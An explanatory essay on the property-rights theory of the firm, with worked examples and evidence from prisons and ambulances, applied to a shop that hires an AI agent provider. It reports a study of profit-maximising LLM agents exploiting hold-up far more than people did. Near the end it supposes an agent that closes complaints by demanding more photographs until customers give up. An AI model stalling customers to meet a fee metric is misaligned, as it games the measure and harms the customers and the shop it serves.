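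This second model may fit some of an agent's decisions better. The shop's agent could offer the customer list to another retailer overnight, before the shopkeeper can renegotiate, and the outcome that never occurs in the 1986 model would then occur. The provider probably also knows more than the shopkeeper about what the agent can do, which makes it harder for them to agree on a price for changing how it works.

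The parties also need enough money to pay for the best arrangement. In the worked example, a shopkeeper who could not raise 24 at the start would be unable to buy the workspace from the provider, even though it would be worth 36 to her.

For ownership to help much, the other party must also be replaceable. The power plant would gain little by buying the mine if it could not replace the mine's manager, and the shopkeeper would gain little by owning the workspace if only the provider could fix the agent.

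Finally, the theory assumes that the parties expect the hold-up when they decide whether to invest. In a laboratory game by Hoppe and Schmitz, a seller could spend 8 euros to adapt a product to one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer then named a price, and the seller could only accept or refuse. In theory, a seller who expects an offer near zero will not adapt the product, but sellers did so in 41.5 percent of pairs.

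In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a game with the same structure to AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and told each agent to maximise its own side's profit. Without a contract, none of the sellers adapted the product. When told that the seller had adapted the product, agents playing the buyer offered at most $1,000 for it, though it was worth at least $22,000 to them. An option that the buyer could let lapse and renegotiate had raised investment among people to 67.2 percent, but it left the agents' investment at zero.

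These are textbook games, so the agents might have been recalling the answer instead of working it out. To check this, Yao and colleagues took a contract that normally makes adapting worthwhile and changed the numbers so that adapting only added cost, and no seller adapted. In a separate game, the two models played a buyer who could invest, and either the buyer or a computer program set the price. The models invested only when they set the price themselves, and they chose the most profitable level in all 768 decisions. These results don't test ownership directly, and letting one side dictate the price is harsher than an equal split. But they suggest that hold-up could be worse between companies that let agents bargain for them than between people.

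### How the answer changes with the bargaining

Schmitz shows that the best owner can change if one side usually gets more than half of the gain. The side that can wait longer, for example, tends to get a larger share. If the shopkeeper in the worked example gets 80 percent, she already has a strong reason to invest, while the provider has very little reason to unless it owns something. The surplus is about 85.8 if the provider owns the workspace and 78.2 if the shopkeeper does. With these figures, the provider should own the workspace whenever the shopkeeper's share is above two-thirds.

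A small shop that deals with a large provider is more likely to have the opposite problem. If the shopkeeper gets only 20 percent, the surplus is about 84.2 when she owns the workspace and 43.8 when the provider does. Her weak bargaining position strengthens the case for giving her the asset.

A more serious objection is that owning an asset can weaken the incentive to invest. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, and Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, reach this result by changing the role of fallbacks in the bargaining.

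In the original model, each party gets its fallback plus half of what is left. Under the alternative rule, the parties split the total equally unless half is less than one party's fallback. In that case, that party gets exactly its fallback and the other gets the rest. Economists call this kind of fallback an outside option and say that it "binds" when it is worth more than half the total.

Property-rights theorists often use the example of a skipper and a chef who can offer a luxury cruise together. *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) assigns numbers to this example. The skipper can raise the cruise's revenue from 80 to 100 by spending 11 on studying charts. If the two separate, a skipper who owns the yacht can earn 60 after studying the charts and 50 otherwise, while a skipper without the yacht can earn 20 either way. The chef can then earn 50 with the yacht and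 20 without it.

| Bargaining rule | Who owns the yacht | Skipper gets without studying | Skipper gets after studying | Gain | Worth the cost of 11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback plus half the gain | The skipper | 55 | 70 | 15 | Yes |
| Fallback plus half the gain | The chef | 25 | 35 | 10 | No |
| Outside option | The skipper | 50 | 60 | 10 | No |
| Outside option | The chef | 30 | 50 | 20 | Yes |

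Under the original rule, the skipper studies the charts only if they own the yacht, but under the outside-option rule, they study only if the chef owns it. Under the outside-option rule, a skipper who owns the yacht gets exactly what they could earn alone, and studying raises that by only 10. If the chef owns the yacht, the chef gets a fixed 50 and the skipper keeps the rest, including the full 20 that studying adds.

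Which rule fits depends on whether the parties can use their alternatives while they are still negotiating. De Meza and Lockwood find that the original results hold if they can. This is true of a shopkeeper who owns the workspace and can run another provider's agent in it month by month while talks with the first provider continue. The outside-option rule fits better if taking the alternative ends the talks for good, for example because the other provider insists on an exclusive three-year contract. *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* argues that this second case describes many negotiations more naturally.

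Even then, ownership may strengthen incentives if the owner can keep part of what the other party invested. Suppose the skipper also has the yacht's keel modified so that it can enter more ports, raising the total cost of investing to 16. If the two separate, the modification is worth 10 to whoever keeps the yacht. When the chef owns the yacht, the modification raises the chef's outside option from 50 to 60, and the skipper gains only 10 from investing. When the skipper owns it, investing raises the skipper's own outside option from 50 to 70, a gain of 20. The skipper therefore invests only as the owner, as in the original theory. De Meza and Lockwood develop this reply to their own objection in *Spillovers, investment incentives and the property rights theory of the firm* (2004).

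Much of what a provider might do for a shop resembles the modification to the keel. When the provider's engineers leave, they take their knowledge of kitchenware with them, but the instructions they have written stay in the workspace. If the shopkeeper owns the workspace, good instructions make it easier for her to replace the provider. The provider therefore has less incentive to do its work well the more of that work she could keep.

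Laboratory experiments give both rules some support. *On the Relation between Asset Ownership and Specific Investments* (Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof, 2001) tested how investment responds when the investor's payoff from not trading increases. Theory predicts that investment stays the same under the original rule and may fall under the outside-option rule. The responses matched these predictions, though people invested more on average than predicted. *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2003) tested the case in which the other party's outside option binds, where theory predicts that the investor keeps the full return. Investment still fell short of the efficient level. When the option did not bind, hold-up was less of a problem than predicted. So the choice of rule seems to matter, but probably less than the theory implies.

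Competition for partners also affects whether ownership helps. Chatterjee and Chiu's *When Does Competition Lead to Efficient Investments?* considers sellers who can make either a product useful to any buyer or one tailored to a single buyer. Suppose a general program is worth 60 to any buyer, and a tailored one is worth 100 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. If buyers outnumber sellers, a seller who owns the necessary assets can get nearly 60 for the general program, because buyers compete for it. The tailored program would bring in only 50, because the seller would have to split its value with the one buyer who wants it.

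A seller with no assets can work only with a buyer who owns everything they both need. They split the value equally whichever program the seller writes. The seller gets 50 for the tailored program and 30 for the general one, so the seller chooses to tailor. When there are as many sellers as buyers, the sellers who own assets also tailor. An agent provider with more customers than it can serve might therefore put its effort into features that any shop could use, and owning the workspace would give it little reason to learn about kitchenware.

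## Dividing several assets among several parties

A shop that uses an AI agent usually depends on several companies and assets. With more than two parties, someone who owns nothing can still gain or lose when an asset passes between two others. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the two-party model to any number of people and assets to study such effects.

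In "Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" (1990), Oliver Hart and John Moore reduce the owner's right to a single power, deciding who may use the asset. In their model, workers expect to bargain later with whoever controls the assets they need, so they tend to learn skills that suit that person.

### How the Shapley value divides a gain

Two parties can split a gain in half. For larger groups, Hart and Moore use the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party a share equal to its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form.

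Suppose the shopkeeper owns the workspace in which her agent runs. Together, she, the agent provider and a photographer who takes her product pictures can earn $120 a day. She and the provider can earn $60 without the photographer, and she and the photographer can earn $30 without the provider. No other combination earns anything. The table lists every order in which the three could arrive and how much each arrival adds to daily earnings.

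| Order of arrival | Shopkeeper adds | Provider adds | Photographer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper, provider, photographer | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Shopkeeper, photographer, provider | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Provider, shopkeeper, photographer | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Provider, photographer, shopkeeper | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographer, shopkeeper, provider | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Photographer, provider, shopkeeper | 120 | 0 | 0 |
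| Average | 55 | 40 | 25 |

If the photographer owned the workspace instead, the shopkeeper and the provider could earn nothing as a pair. The same calculation would then give the shopkeeper $45 a day, the provider $30 and the photographer $45. The provider would get $10 a day less, although it owns nothing in either case.

The general formula for party *i* is

$$B_i=\sum_{S\ni i} p(S)\,\big[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\big],\qquad p(S)=\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}$$

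Here *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* can earn with the assets its members control, *s* is the number of people in *S*, and *n* is the total number of people. With three people, the weight *p* is 1/3 for the full group, 1/6 for each pair and 1/3 for a person alone.

As in the two-party example, people invest only in their own skills, and an extra partner or asset never lowers the return on those skills. An investor is then sure of the full return only in the orders where they arrive last. Everyone therefore invests too little, and the best ownership arrangement reduces this shortfall the most.

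### The tycoon, the skipper and the chef

In Hart and Moore's version of the yacht example, the skipper and the chef have only one possible customer, a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon. The chef and the tycoon could easily hire another skipper. The bargaining starts after the chef has paid for the training.

If the skipper owns the yacht, all three parties are needed to produce the 240, so each gets a third. The chef would receive 80 for a skill that costs 100 to learn, and so does not learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can produce the 240 without the skipper. The chef then gets half, or 120, and learns the skill. The same is true if the chef owns the yacht.

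Now suppose the skipper can also spend 100, on learning the history of the local islands, and that this adds another 240.

| Who owns the yacht | Chef's return on learning | Skipper's return on learning | Who learns | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef | 120 | 80 | The chef | 140 |
| The skipper | 80 | 120 | The skipper | 140 |
| The tycoon | 120 | 120 | Both | 280 |

The tycoon should own the yacht despite investing nothing. The chef and the skipper must each reach an agreement with the tycoon anyway, so making the tycoon the owner adds nobody to either negotiation.

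### Working rules and their exceptions

Hart and Moore call a person indispensable to an asset if, without that person, the asset adds nothing to the return on anyone else's investment. That person should own the asset. If everyone is indispensable, ownership makes no difference, because nothing can happen until all of them agree. If a project needs most of a group but could go ahead without a few members, Hart and Moore recommend majority voting, roughly as in a partnership.

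The rule can also fail when people choose what to learn as well as how much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chef can learn either of two cuisines for free and that this skipper is hard to replace. Seafood is worth 240 with the skipper aboard and 60 without. Roasts are worth 210 with the skipper and 180 without. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef gets a third of the value with the skipper aboard, which is 80 for seafood and 70 for roasts, and so picks seafood. If the tycoon owns it, the chef also gets a sixth of what the chef and the tycoon could earn without the skipper. Seafood then brings the chef 80 + 10 = 90 and roasts bring 70 + 30 = 100, so the chef picks roasts, the less valuable cuisine, to depend less on the skipper.

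Assets that are useless apart should have one owner. Hart and Moore split the yacht into a galley and a hull, let the tycoon invest as well, and assume that other customers can now use the yacht. Each person's investment is worth 240. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each of them keeps 120 of that, and the tycoon, who needs both owners' agreement, keeps 80. If the chef owns both parts, the chef keeps the full 240 and the tycoon's return rises to 120. The skipper still gets 120, because the skipper needs the chef's agreement in either case.

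The same reasoning shows how a merger affects an outsider. Suppose an hour of the shopkeeper's training is worth $10 to the business if she can use the assets of two other companies, and $4 if she can use neither. If each company's asset is useless without the other's, she gets $6 for the hour under the Shapley weights while the companies are separate and $7 once they merge. If either asset can replace the other, she gets $8 while the companies compete and $7 once they merge. A shop that could use either of two rival agent providers should therefore not welcome their merger, but it might gain if its provider merged with the maker of a database that the agent cannot work without.

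Unrelated assets should have separate owners. If the tycoon bought a bakery on shore, the baker would have to share the return on any new skill with someone who added nothing to it. Hart and Moore use this to explain why firms gain from growth at first but lose from it later, when they run out of complementary assets to buy and start adding unrelated ones.

Hart and Moore also advise against giving two people a veto over the same asset, because the asset then strengthens neither person's fallback. Joint ownership did badly in the two-party example for the same reason. Dividing votes can work better. When several oil refineries depend on one pipeline and the pipeline operator's own investment matters little, Hart and Moore would divide the votes among the refineries. In practice, refineries' shares do tend to follow their use of the pipeline. Giving an outsider a casting vote can also help.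 Suppose two people both need one asset, and each could replace the other. If one of them owns it, the owner keeps the full return on investing and the other keeps half. With an outsider as the third voter, each keeps two-thirds. Tossing a coin for ownership after they have invested would raise this to three-quarters on average, though few businesses would agree to it.

The advice against vetoes assumes that people invest in their own skills. If two people instead build something to sell and only one of them owns it, the other gains nothing from building it well. Joint ownership may then be better, because it makes them share the proceeds.

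All these rules are meant to strengthen incentives, so they can give the wrong answer when people would otherwise invest too much. Splitting complementary assets or keeping an asset from an indispensable partner might then help. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) note that taking an asset away from someone can also discourage them from fighting over shares. The rules depend less on the Shapley value. In simple cases like the yacht, they require only that a person's share shrink as more people's consent becomes necessary. Hart and Moore expect similar rules to hold if negotiations sometimes break down, because these rules also reduce the number of agreements people have to reach.

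### When the asset is knowledge

Machines and yachts can be transferred, but much of their value depends on knowledge in somebody's head. Erik Brynjolfsson's *Information Assets, Technology and Organization* (1994) adds an "information asset" to the theory and treats it like property. The framework can show, for example, when informed workers are more likely to own a firm than to be its employees.

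Suppose a café manager knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and the ovens are no use to anyone who lacks that knowledge. The knowledge and the ovens are complementary, so one party should control both. Nobody can buy the knowledge, so the manager should own the ovens.

The argument changes once somebody else can obtain the knowledge. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) describes a wholesaler who improves products and a retailer who knows local demand. If their efforts are *W* and *R*, revenue is √(*WR*), and each party's cost is half the square of its effort. While each has essential information, they split the revenue equally. Each then puts in an effort of 1/4, and the total surplus is 3/16. If the wholesaler can predict local demand from data, it can hire the retailer and pay only for the effort. Each then puts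 in 1/2 and the total surplus rises to 1/4, but the wholesaler takes all of it, so the retailer's surplus falls from 3/32 to zero.

This example may overstate the benefits of centralisation, because it assumes the wholesaler can contract for exactly the right amount of the retailer's effort. It still shows that a more efficient arrangement can leave the person who supplied the knowledge worse off.

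### Headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how advanced AI would affect this balance. They are responding to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning must fail because no single mind can gather the local knowledge scattered among many people.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might, for example, run two cafés in a chain. Headquarters owns both cafés under central ownership, while each manager owns one under local ownership. All three parties invest in the business and then divide the gains according to the Shapley value. The managers can work with each other only if headquarters takes part.

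Let *r* be the return on an extra unit of a manager's investment when that manager and headquarters work with one café. The coordination multiplier λ measures how much the return grows when headquarters can direct both cafés together, so it becomes λ*r*. The local-autonomy share α is the fraction of *r* that a manager who owns the café can achieve without headquarters. Let *R* be the return when all three work together, which is the same whoever owns the cafés. The manager's incentive to invest is

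$$\text{central: }\ \tfrac13R+\tfrac16\lambda r\qquad\qquad \text{local: }\ \tfrac13R+\tfrac16 r+\tfrac12\alpha r$$

The last term has a weight of one-half because a manager arrives before headquarters in half of the possible orders, and has to work alone in those. Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

$$\lambda>1+3\alpha$$

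With α = 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6 for central ownership to be better. If *r* is 30 and λ is exactly 1.6, the terms that differ between the two arrangements are 48/6 = 8 under central ownership and 30/6 + 6/2 = 8 under local ownership. If managers can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination favours central ownership. If they do just as well alone, λ must exceed 4.

The condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership must be better once it gives the managers more reason to invest too. Below the threshold, the managers have less reason to invest under central ownership, but it may still be better if headquarters' investment matters enough.

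This assumes that the managers' knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, headquarters can't use either café without its manager, even if it owns both. When one manager is missing, that manager's café adds nothing to what headquarters and the other manager can do, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Central ownership leaves headquarters' incentive unchanged and takes away the managers' fallback, so the managers should own the cafés however valuable coordination would be.

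AI can change this by recording what managers know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that digitise paper records, learn working habits from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns no person could list. Once headquarters can hold this knowledge, the choice again depends on λ and α.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it collects. If it can handle only *K* of *N* cafés, the sufficient condition, with identical managers, becomes

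$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

For ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five cafés, and about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI that raises *K* therefore favours the centre even if it records no new knowledge.

### Whether AI really favours the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their early evidence mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of US sales has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Across the economy, firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger.

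The Mrs. Fields case fits the model closely, since headquarters took over decisions that shop managers used to make. The market-share figures are weaker evidence. They show that big companies sell more, which could have many causes, but little about who makes decisions inside those companies. Most of this also happened before capable AI agents existed. The most direct test of an agent that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small shop and failed to make a profit.

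Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that work against centralizing control. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as how to read a customer's face or what to do in a very rare situation. A distant controller may react too slowly, which is why a rover on Mars has to operate autonomously. Contracts between AI systems will have gaps too, so a local system may need residual rights to deal with surprises. Privacy and competition law can prevent a company from pooling data, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. They expect most of these limits to matter less as AI improves.

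Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also flow outwards. Staff at a franchise's headquarters know much about marketing and supply chains that nobody has written down, while the franchise's manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting and stock control that only a large chain could once afford. Goldfarb adds that platforms such as Shopify already coordinate many small sellers who make their own business decisions, and that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did computers or the internet.

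Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider knowledge moving outwards, but they think that when the parts of a business depend heavily on one another, coordination will still favour the centre. Goldfarb argues, in effect, that AI will raise α. If a café owner with AI can achieve 60 percent of *r* alone instead of 20 percent, λ must exceed 2.8 instead of 1.6. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to settle the matter, and the answer probably differs between industries. The platform example suggests that a business can buy coordination without giving up its assets, although this depends on what the platform is allowed to do with the seller's account.

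### The shop's customer list and its agent's instructions

The shopkeeper faces the same problem if she wants to switch agent providers after a year. She has a customer list and a long set of instructions that she and the provider have refined by correcting the agent's mistakes. Her contract and privacy law will determine what each side may keep. The theory can help her decide what to ask for before she signs.

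The seller should keep the customer list. She supplies the goods these customers buy and has the most reason to look after the relationship, whereas the provider that sends the emails could be replaced. The order histories and the agent's notes on each customer should stay with the list, because all three are worth much less apart.

*Ownership Principles for Distributed Database Design* (Van Alstyne, Brynjolfsson and Madnick, 1992) describes what can happen when the people who supply data do not control it. Local branches of a national post office sent their figures to a central office, which was slow to send back reports. The late reports were of little use to the branches, so they had little reason to send accurate figures, and the central office's accounts suffered. A shopkeeper whose provider controlled her customer list might similarly stop correcting old addresses.

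She can own the list and still let the provider use it. In *Why Not One Big Database?*, Van Alstyne, Brynjolfsson and Madnick define the owner of data as the party that decides what others may do with it and can later withdraw their access. By that definition, a download button alone doesn't make her the owner if the provider can keep using its own copy. She also needs the provider to delete that copy when she leaves, and some way to check that it has.

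The instructions are harder to assign. They contain much of what she knows about kitchenware, such as which suppliers deliver late and which pans customers return. The provider needs her as long as this knowledge is only in her head. Once it is in a file the provider controls, the provider could use it to serve a competing shop, and she could end up like the retailer whose knowledge the wholesaler no longer had to pay for. If she expects this, she has a reason to teach the agent less.

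Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition is a rough guide to the choice if we treat the provider as headquarters and two of its client shops as the managers. λ represents what the provider may gain from combining what it learns in both shops. Each shop's α depends on how well its instructions would work with another provider's agent. The condition favours the provider when λ exceeds 1.6 if the instructions would keep 20 percent of their value, but λ must exceed 3.4 if they are in plain language and would keep 80 percent. The case for letting the shop own its instructions is therefore stronger when they are easy to move.

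However, letting the shopkeeper keep the whole file would weaken the provider's incentive to improve it, as with the workspace. Hart and Moore's advice against joint control may fail here, since both sides have invested in something that outlasts their relationship. But giving the provider a veto would leave her unable to use the instructions elsewhere just when she needs them. Dividing the file by content may be better, because each side would then own what it is better placed to improve. The shopkeeper would keep whatever concerns her suppliers, products and customers, and the provider would keep general methods, such as how to check stock before placing an order.

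That division works only if her part is useful without the provider's. Van Alstyne and colleagues describe how DIALOG, a company that resold access to a chemical database owned by another organisation, CAS, tried to improve how its customers searched it. Their contract prevented CAS from withdrawing the database, but CAS changed the underlying format, which made the improvements impossible, and the two ended up in court. An agent provider could do similar damage by moving her instructions into a format that only its own software can read. She should ask for a version that another company's agent can run, and test it before she spends months correcting this one.

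## Weighing cost savings against quality the contract leaves out

In the examples so far, nobody's investment directly harmed anyone else. But a provider can put effort into cutting costs in ways that make a service worse. If the contract does not mention the part that gets worse, the provider keeps the saving and the customer bears the harm.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) apply the property-rights theory to this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asking when a government should run a service with its own employees and when it should hire a private contractor. As with mergers, the choice matters only because contracts have gaps.

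### Two kinds of effort

In the model, one manager runs a facility such as a prison. The manager and the government agree on a basic service and a price, which is a fee if the manager is a contractor and a wage if the manager is an employee. The manager then looks for improvements. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs, which saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*). Effort *i* goes into raising quality, which adds β(*i*) after any extra running costs. The benefit to society and the cost of running the facility are

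$$B=B_0-b(e)+\beta(i),\qquad C=C_0-c(e)$$

The effort itself costs the manager *e* + *i*. Neither kind of change breaches the contract. As in the 1986 model, both sides can see the manager's effort but cannot prove it in court.

Any change in how the facility works needs the consent of whoever has residual control. Residual control can belong to someone other than the building's legal owner. For example, a company with a five-year right to run a government's prison has residual control for those five years.

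A private contractor can therefore cut costs without asking anyone. To be paid for better quality, it has to negotiate a new price with the government, and it gets half the gain. Leaving out the fixed amounts, the contractor maximises

$$c(e)+\tfrac12\beta(i)-e-i$$

The harm *b*(*e*) does not appear, because the government bears all of it.

A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the two sides bargain over what each change is worth after counting the harm. The government may also be able to use part of an idea without the employee, by hiring somebody else to carry it out. If *m* is the share of the gain that depends on this particular employee, the employee maximises

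$$\tfrac m2\big[c(e)-b(e)+\beta(i)\big]-e-i$$

The socially best choice maximises *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + β(*i*) − *e* − *i*. The contractor puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality. The employee takes the harm to quality into account but gets at most half of any gain, so puts too little effort into both.

### A worked example

Suppose effort *e* saves 20√*e* and destroys quality worth 15√*e*. The contractor increases effort until one more unit saves only 1, which happens when 10/√*e* = 1, or *e* = 100. This saves 200, so the contractor gains 100 after subtracting the effort of 100. Quality falls by 150, so society as a whole loses 50.

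The best choice of *e* maximizes the difference between saving and harm, 5√*e*, minus the cost, *e*. This occurs where 2.5/√*e* = 1, so *e* is 6.25 and the net gain is 12.5 − 6.25 = 6.25. A public employee whom nobody could replace gets half of the difference and so chooses an *e* of about 1.56, which still gives a net gain of about 4.69.

Once the contractor has found the saving, using it makes sense because it saves 200 and destroys only 150, so the government would not offer enough to stop it. The waste comes earlier, when the contractor spends 100 to find a change worth only 50 on net.

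Now let effort on quality add 20√*i*. The table compares a contractor with two employees, one whom nobody could replace (*m* = 1) and one who is easy to replace (*m* = 0.2).

| Who runs the service | Effort on cost | Net gain from it | Effort on quality | Net gain from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 6.25 | 6.25 | 100 | 100 | 106.25 |
| Private contractor | 100 | −50 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
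| Employee, *m* = 1 | 1.56 | 4.69 | 25 | 75 | 79.69 |
| Employee, *m* = 0.2 | 0.06 | 1.19 | 1 | 19 | 20.19 |

With these figures, the contractor is the better choice only if *m* is below about a quarter, that is, if the government could get most of the value of an employee's ideas without the employee.

Hart and colleagues prove more generally that private provision is better when cost cutting does little harm to quality, or when there is little cost to cut and employees are easy to replace. Public provision is better when the harm nearly cancels the saving and either quality improvements matter little or employees are hard to replace. Private provision is always cheaper in the model, but its quality may be higher or lower.

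### Prisons, rubbish and foreign policy

When Hart and colleagues wrote, private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10 percent less per prisoner than public ones, mainly because they paid guards less. Contracts with private prisons could be very detailed. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for prisons, including rules on calories and the time between meals. But its standard on force allowed guards to use it only "as a last resort" in justifiable cases, which left much to their judgement. The standards also required 120 hours of training in a guard's first year but specified little about its quality.

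The evidence on quality was thin. A Tennessee state report rated one private and two public prisons highly, yet the private one had recorded 214 injuries over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 in the public ones. Different reporting habits may explain part of the gap. In New Jersey, Esmor won a contract to hold immigrants awaiting deportation by underbidding a competitor. It hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract allowed. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Esmor had also broken its contract by undertraining them, so part of the failure came from weak enforcement, which a better-written contract would not have fixed.

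Hart and colleagues conclude that the case against private prisons is plausible, and that it is stronger when the prisons are maximum-security, because guards there rely most on the threat of force. They favour private rubbish collection because careless work does little lasting damage. They also favour private weapons makers, because a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is very important. They would leave foreign policy to government employees, because nobody can specify in advance what it will require and a contractor could charge for every change in policy.

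They would keep the armed forces public for a different reason. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss the general at once, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late.

This analysis assumes that the government acts for the public. A corrupt politician may privatise too much, because selling a contract cheaply can earn a larger bribe than appointing a manager. A politician who wants to reward public-sector unions may privatise too little.

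### What later studies found

In *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, Mukherjee (2021) studied 26,593 prison terms in Mississippi that began between 1996 and 2004. The state paid private prisons mainly by the day for each occupied bed. It sent different kinds of prisoners to private and public prisons, so a direct comparison would be misleading. But it filled new private beds within about two weeks, so a prisoner's chance of going to a private prison depended partly on how many beds opened during the sentence. Mukherjee used this variation to estimate that prisoners in private prisons served about 90 extra days, or 4.8 percent of their sentences. The extra time cancelled about 48 percent of the expected saving. The estimated effect on reoffending was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

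Parole boards consider breaches of prison rules, and 46 percent of prisoners in private prisons had at least one breach on record, compared with 18 percent in public prisons. The gap shrinks to between 9 and 14 percentage points after adjusting for recorded differences between the prisoners. This comparison does not use the bed openings, so unrecorded differences may account for some of the remaining gap.

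The companies were paid by the day, which suggests that they held on to prisoners deliberately. In an American Economic Association interview, *American capitalism and incarceration* (2021), Mukherjee offers another explanation, that private prisons lose guards quickly and inexperienced guards report more breaches. Private guards in Mississippi earned about $35,000 a year and public guards about $50,000. If Mukherjee is right, the longer stays were a side effect of cheap staffing, much as in the model, and the daily payment gave the companies little reason to shorten them.

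The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016) compared 14 private prisons with 14 public ones. The private prisons did worse on six of eight measures of safety and security, and better on the other two, drug tests and sexual misconduct. The inspectors could not adjust for differences between the prisoners, and GEO Group, which ran some of the private prisons, objected that the two groups of prisons were not alike. Separately from this comparison, the review reported that the Bureau of Prisons, to save money, had set no minimum staffing level in its contract for a prison in Reeves County, Texas, and added one only after a riot in 2009.

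Other research is mixed. *Privatized Jails* (2024) matched people in private jails with similar people in public ones and found that those in private jails felt less safe. A review, *Current status of prison privatization research on American prisons and jails*, finds that private and public facilities have about the same cost and quality on average, with some sign that people released from private prisons reoffend more, but it warns that good studies are scarce. The prison evidence is consistent with the model but does not confirm it.

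Ambulances provide a much better test. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, used data on more than a million ambulance trips in Stockholm between 2009 and 2016. Dispatchers there choose an ambulance by distance and availability, regardless of who owns it. Neighbours may therefore get a public or a private ambulance by chance, so they compared patients within blocks of about 190 by 140 metres.

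The contracts set targets for how quickly crews responded to calls, with fines for slow responses, and the county monitored how long crews took to reach the patient. Private crews responded 8 percent faster and reached patients 7 percent faster. They also cost about €94 an hour, compared with €117 for public crews. But the contracts did not cover whether patients survived, and patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4 percent more likely to die within three years, which is about 420 additional deaths for each year of service.

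Private crews left 32 percent more patients at home and identified fewer cases of heart disease. The two kinds of crew did not differ on cardiac arrest, which is hard to misdiagnose. The companies received a fixed annual fee, so they earned nothing by leaving someone at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors point instead to the companies' staffing, which involved longer shifts, more temporary workers and less training on the job. They value the lost years of life at no less than a quarter of the service's total cost, considerably more than the county saved.

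### Whether competition, reputation or better measures help

Competition can remove the problem if customers can judge quality and leave. A contractor whose price falls by 15√*e* when it does 15√*e* of harm will choose *e* = 6.25 without being told to. Hart and colleagues think this makes a strong case for private schools that compete for pupils who hold government vouchers, although critics fear that such schools would avoid children who are expensive to teach. Competition should work less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell that a hospital has skimped on their care. Prisoners could judge prisons, but they might prefer one that tolerates drugs or makes escape easy.

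Competition for the contract is a weaker safeguard. Stockholm's private ambulance companies had won auctions, and Esmor had won by bidding low. Users' ability to change provider afterwards seems to matter more. *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) studied Swedish elderly care from 1990 to 2009, as it opened to private providers. Knutsson and Tyrefors report that private homes there had lower mortality than public ones, and suggest that the result for ambulances may be the opposite because patients don't choose their ambulance provider.

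Reputation is similarly limited. It gives a company that wants its contract renewed a reason to protect the quality the buyer notices, but detecting the extra deaths in Stockholm took careful statistical analysis of a million trips. Non-profit providers may help where reputation cannot, since they have less to gain from lowering quality to save money. Several studies have found that non-profit nursing homes do better than for-profit ones.

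The remaining reply is that governments write poor contracts and should measure more. Paying ambulance companies by patient survival would require a lot of data and a way to stop them from gaming the measure. Mukherjee sees similar difficulties in paying prisons by reoffending rates, and puts more hope in closer monitoring. Stockholm has since tightened its ambulance contracts, and *Procure Better*, a project at the Swedish research institute IFN, is examining whether the stricter terms solve the problem.

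### A provider whose agent may choose the means

Suppose the shopkeeper pays the agent provider a fee for each customer complaint the agent closes, and the contract forbids only lies and insults. The agent could close complaints by solving them, or by asking for more photographs of the broken pan until the customer gives up. The provider collects the fee either way, but in the second case the shop loses goodwill, which the contract does not mention. If the provider needed the shopkeeper's permission for each change of method, its position would be closer to that of the public employee. It would have to take the shop's goodwill into account, but would gain less from finding a better way to handle complaints.

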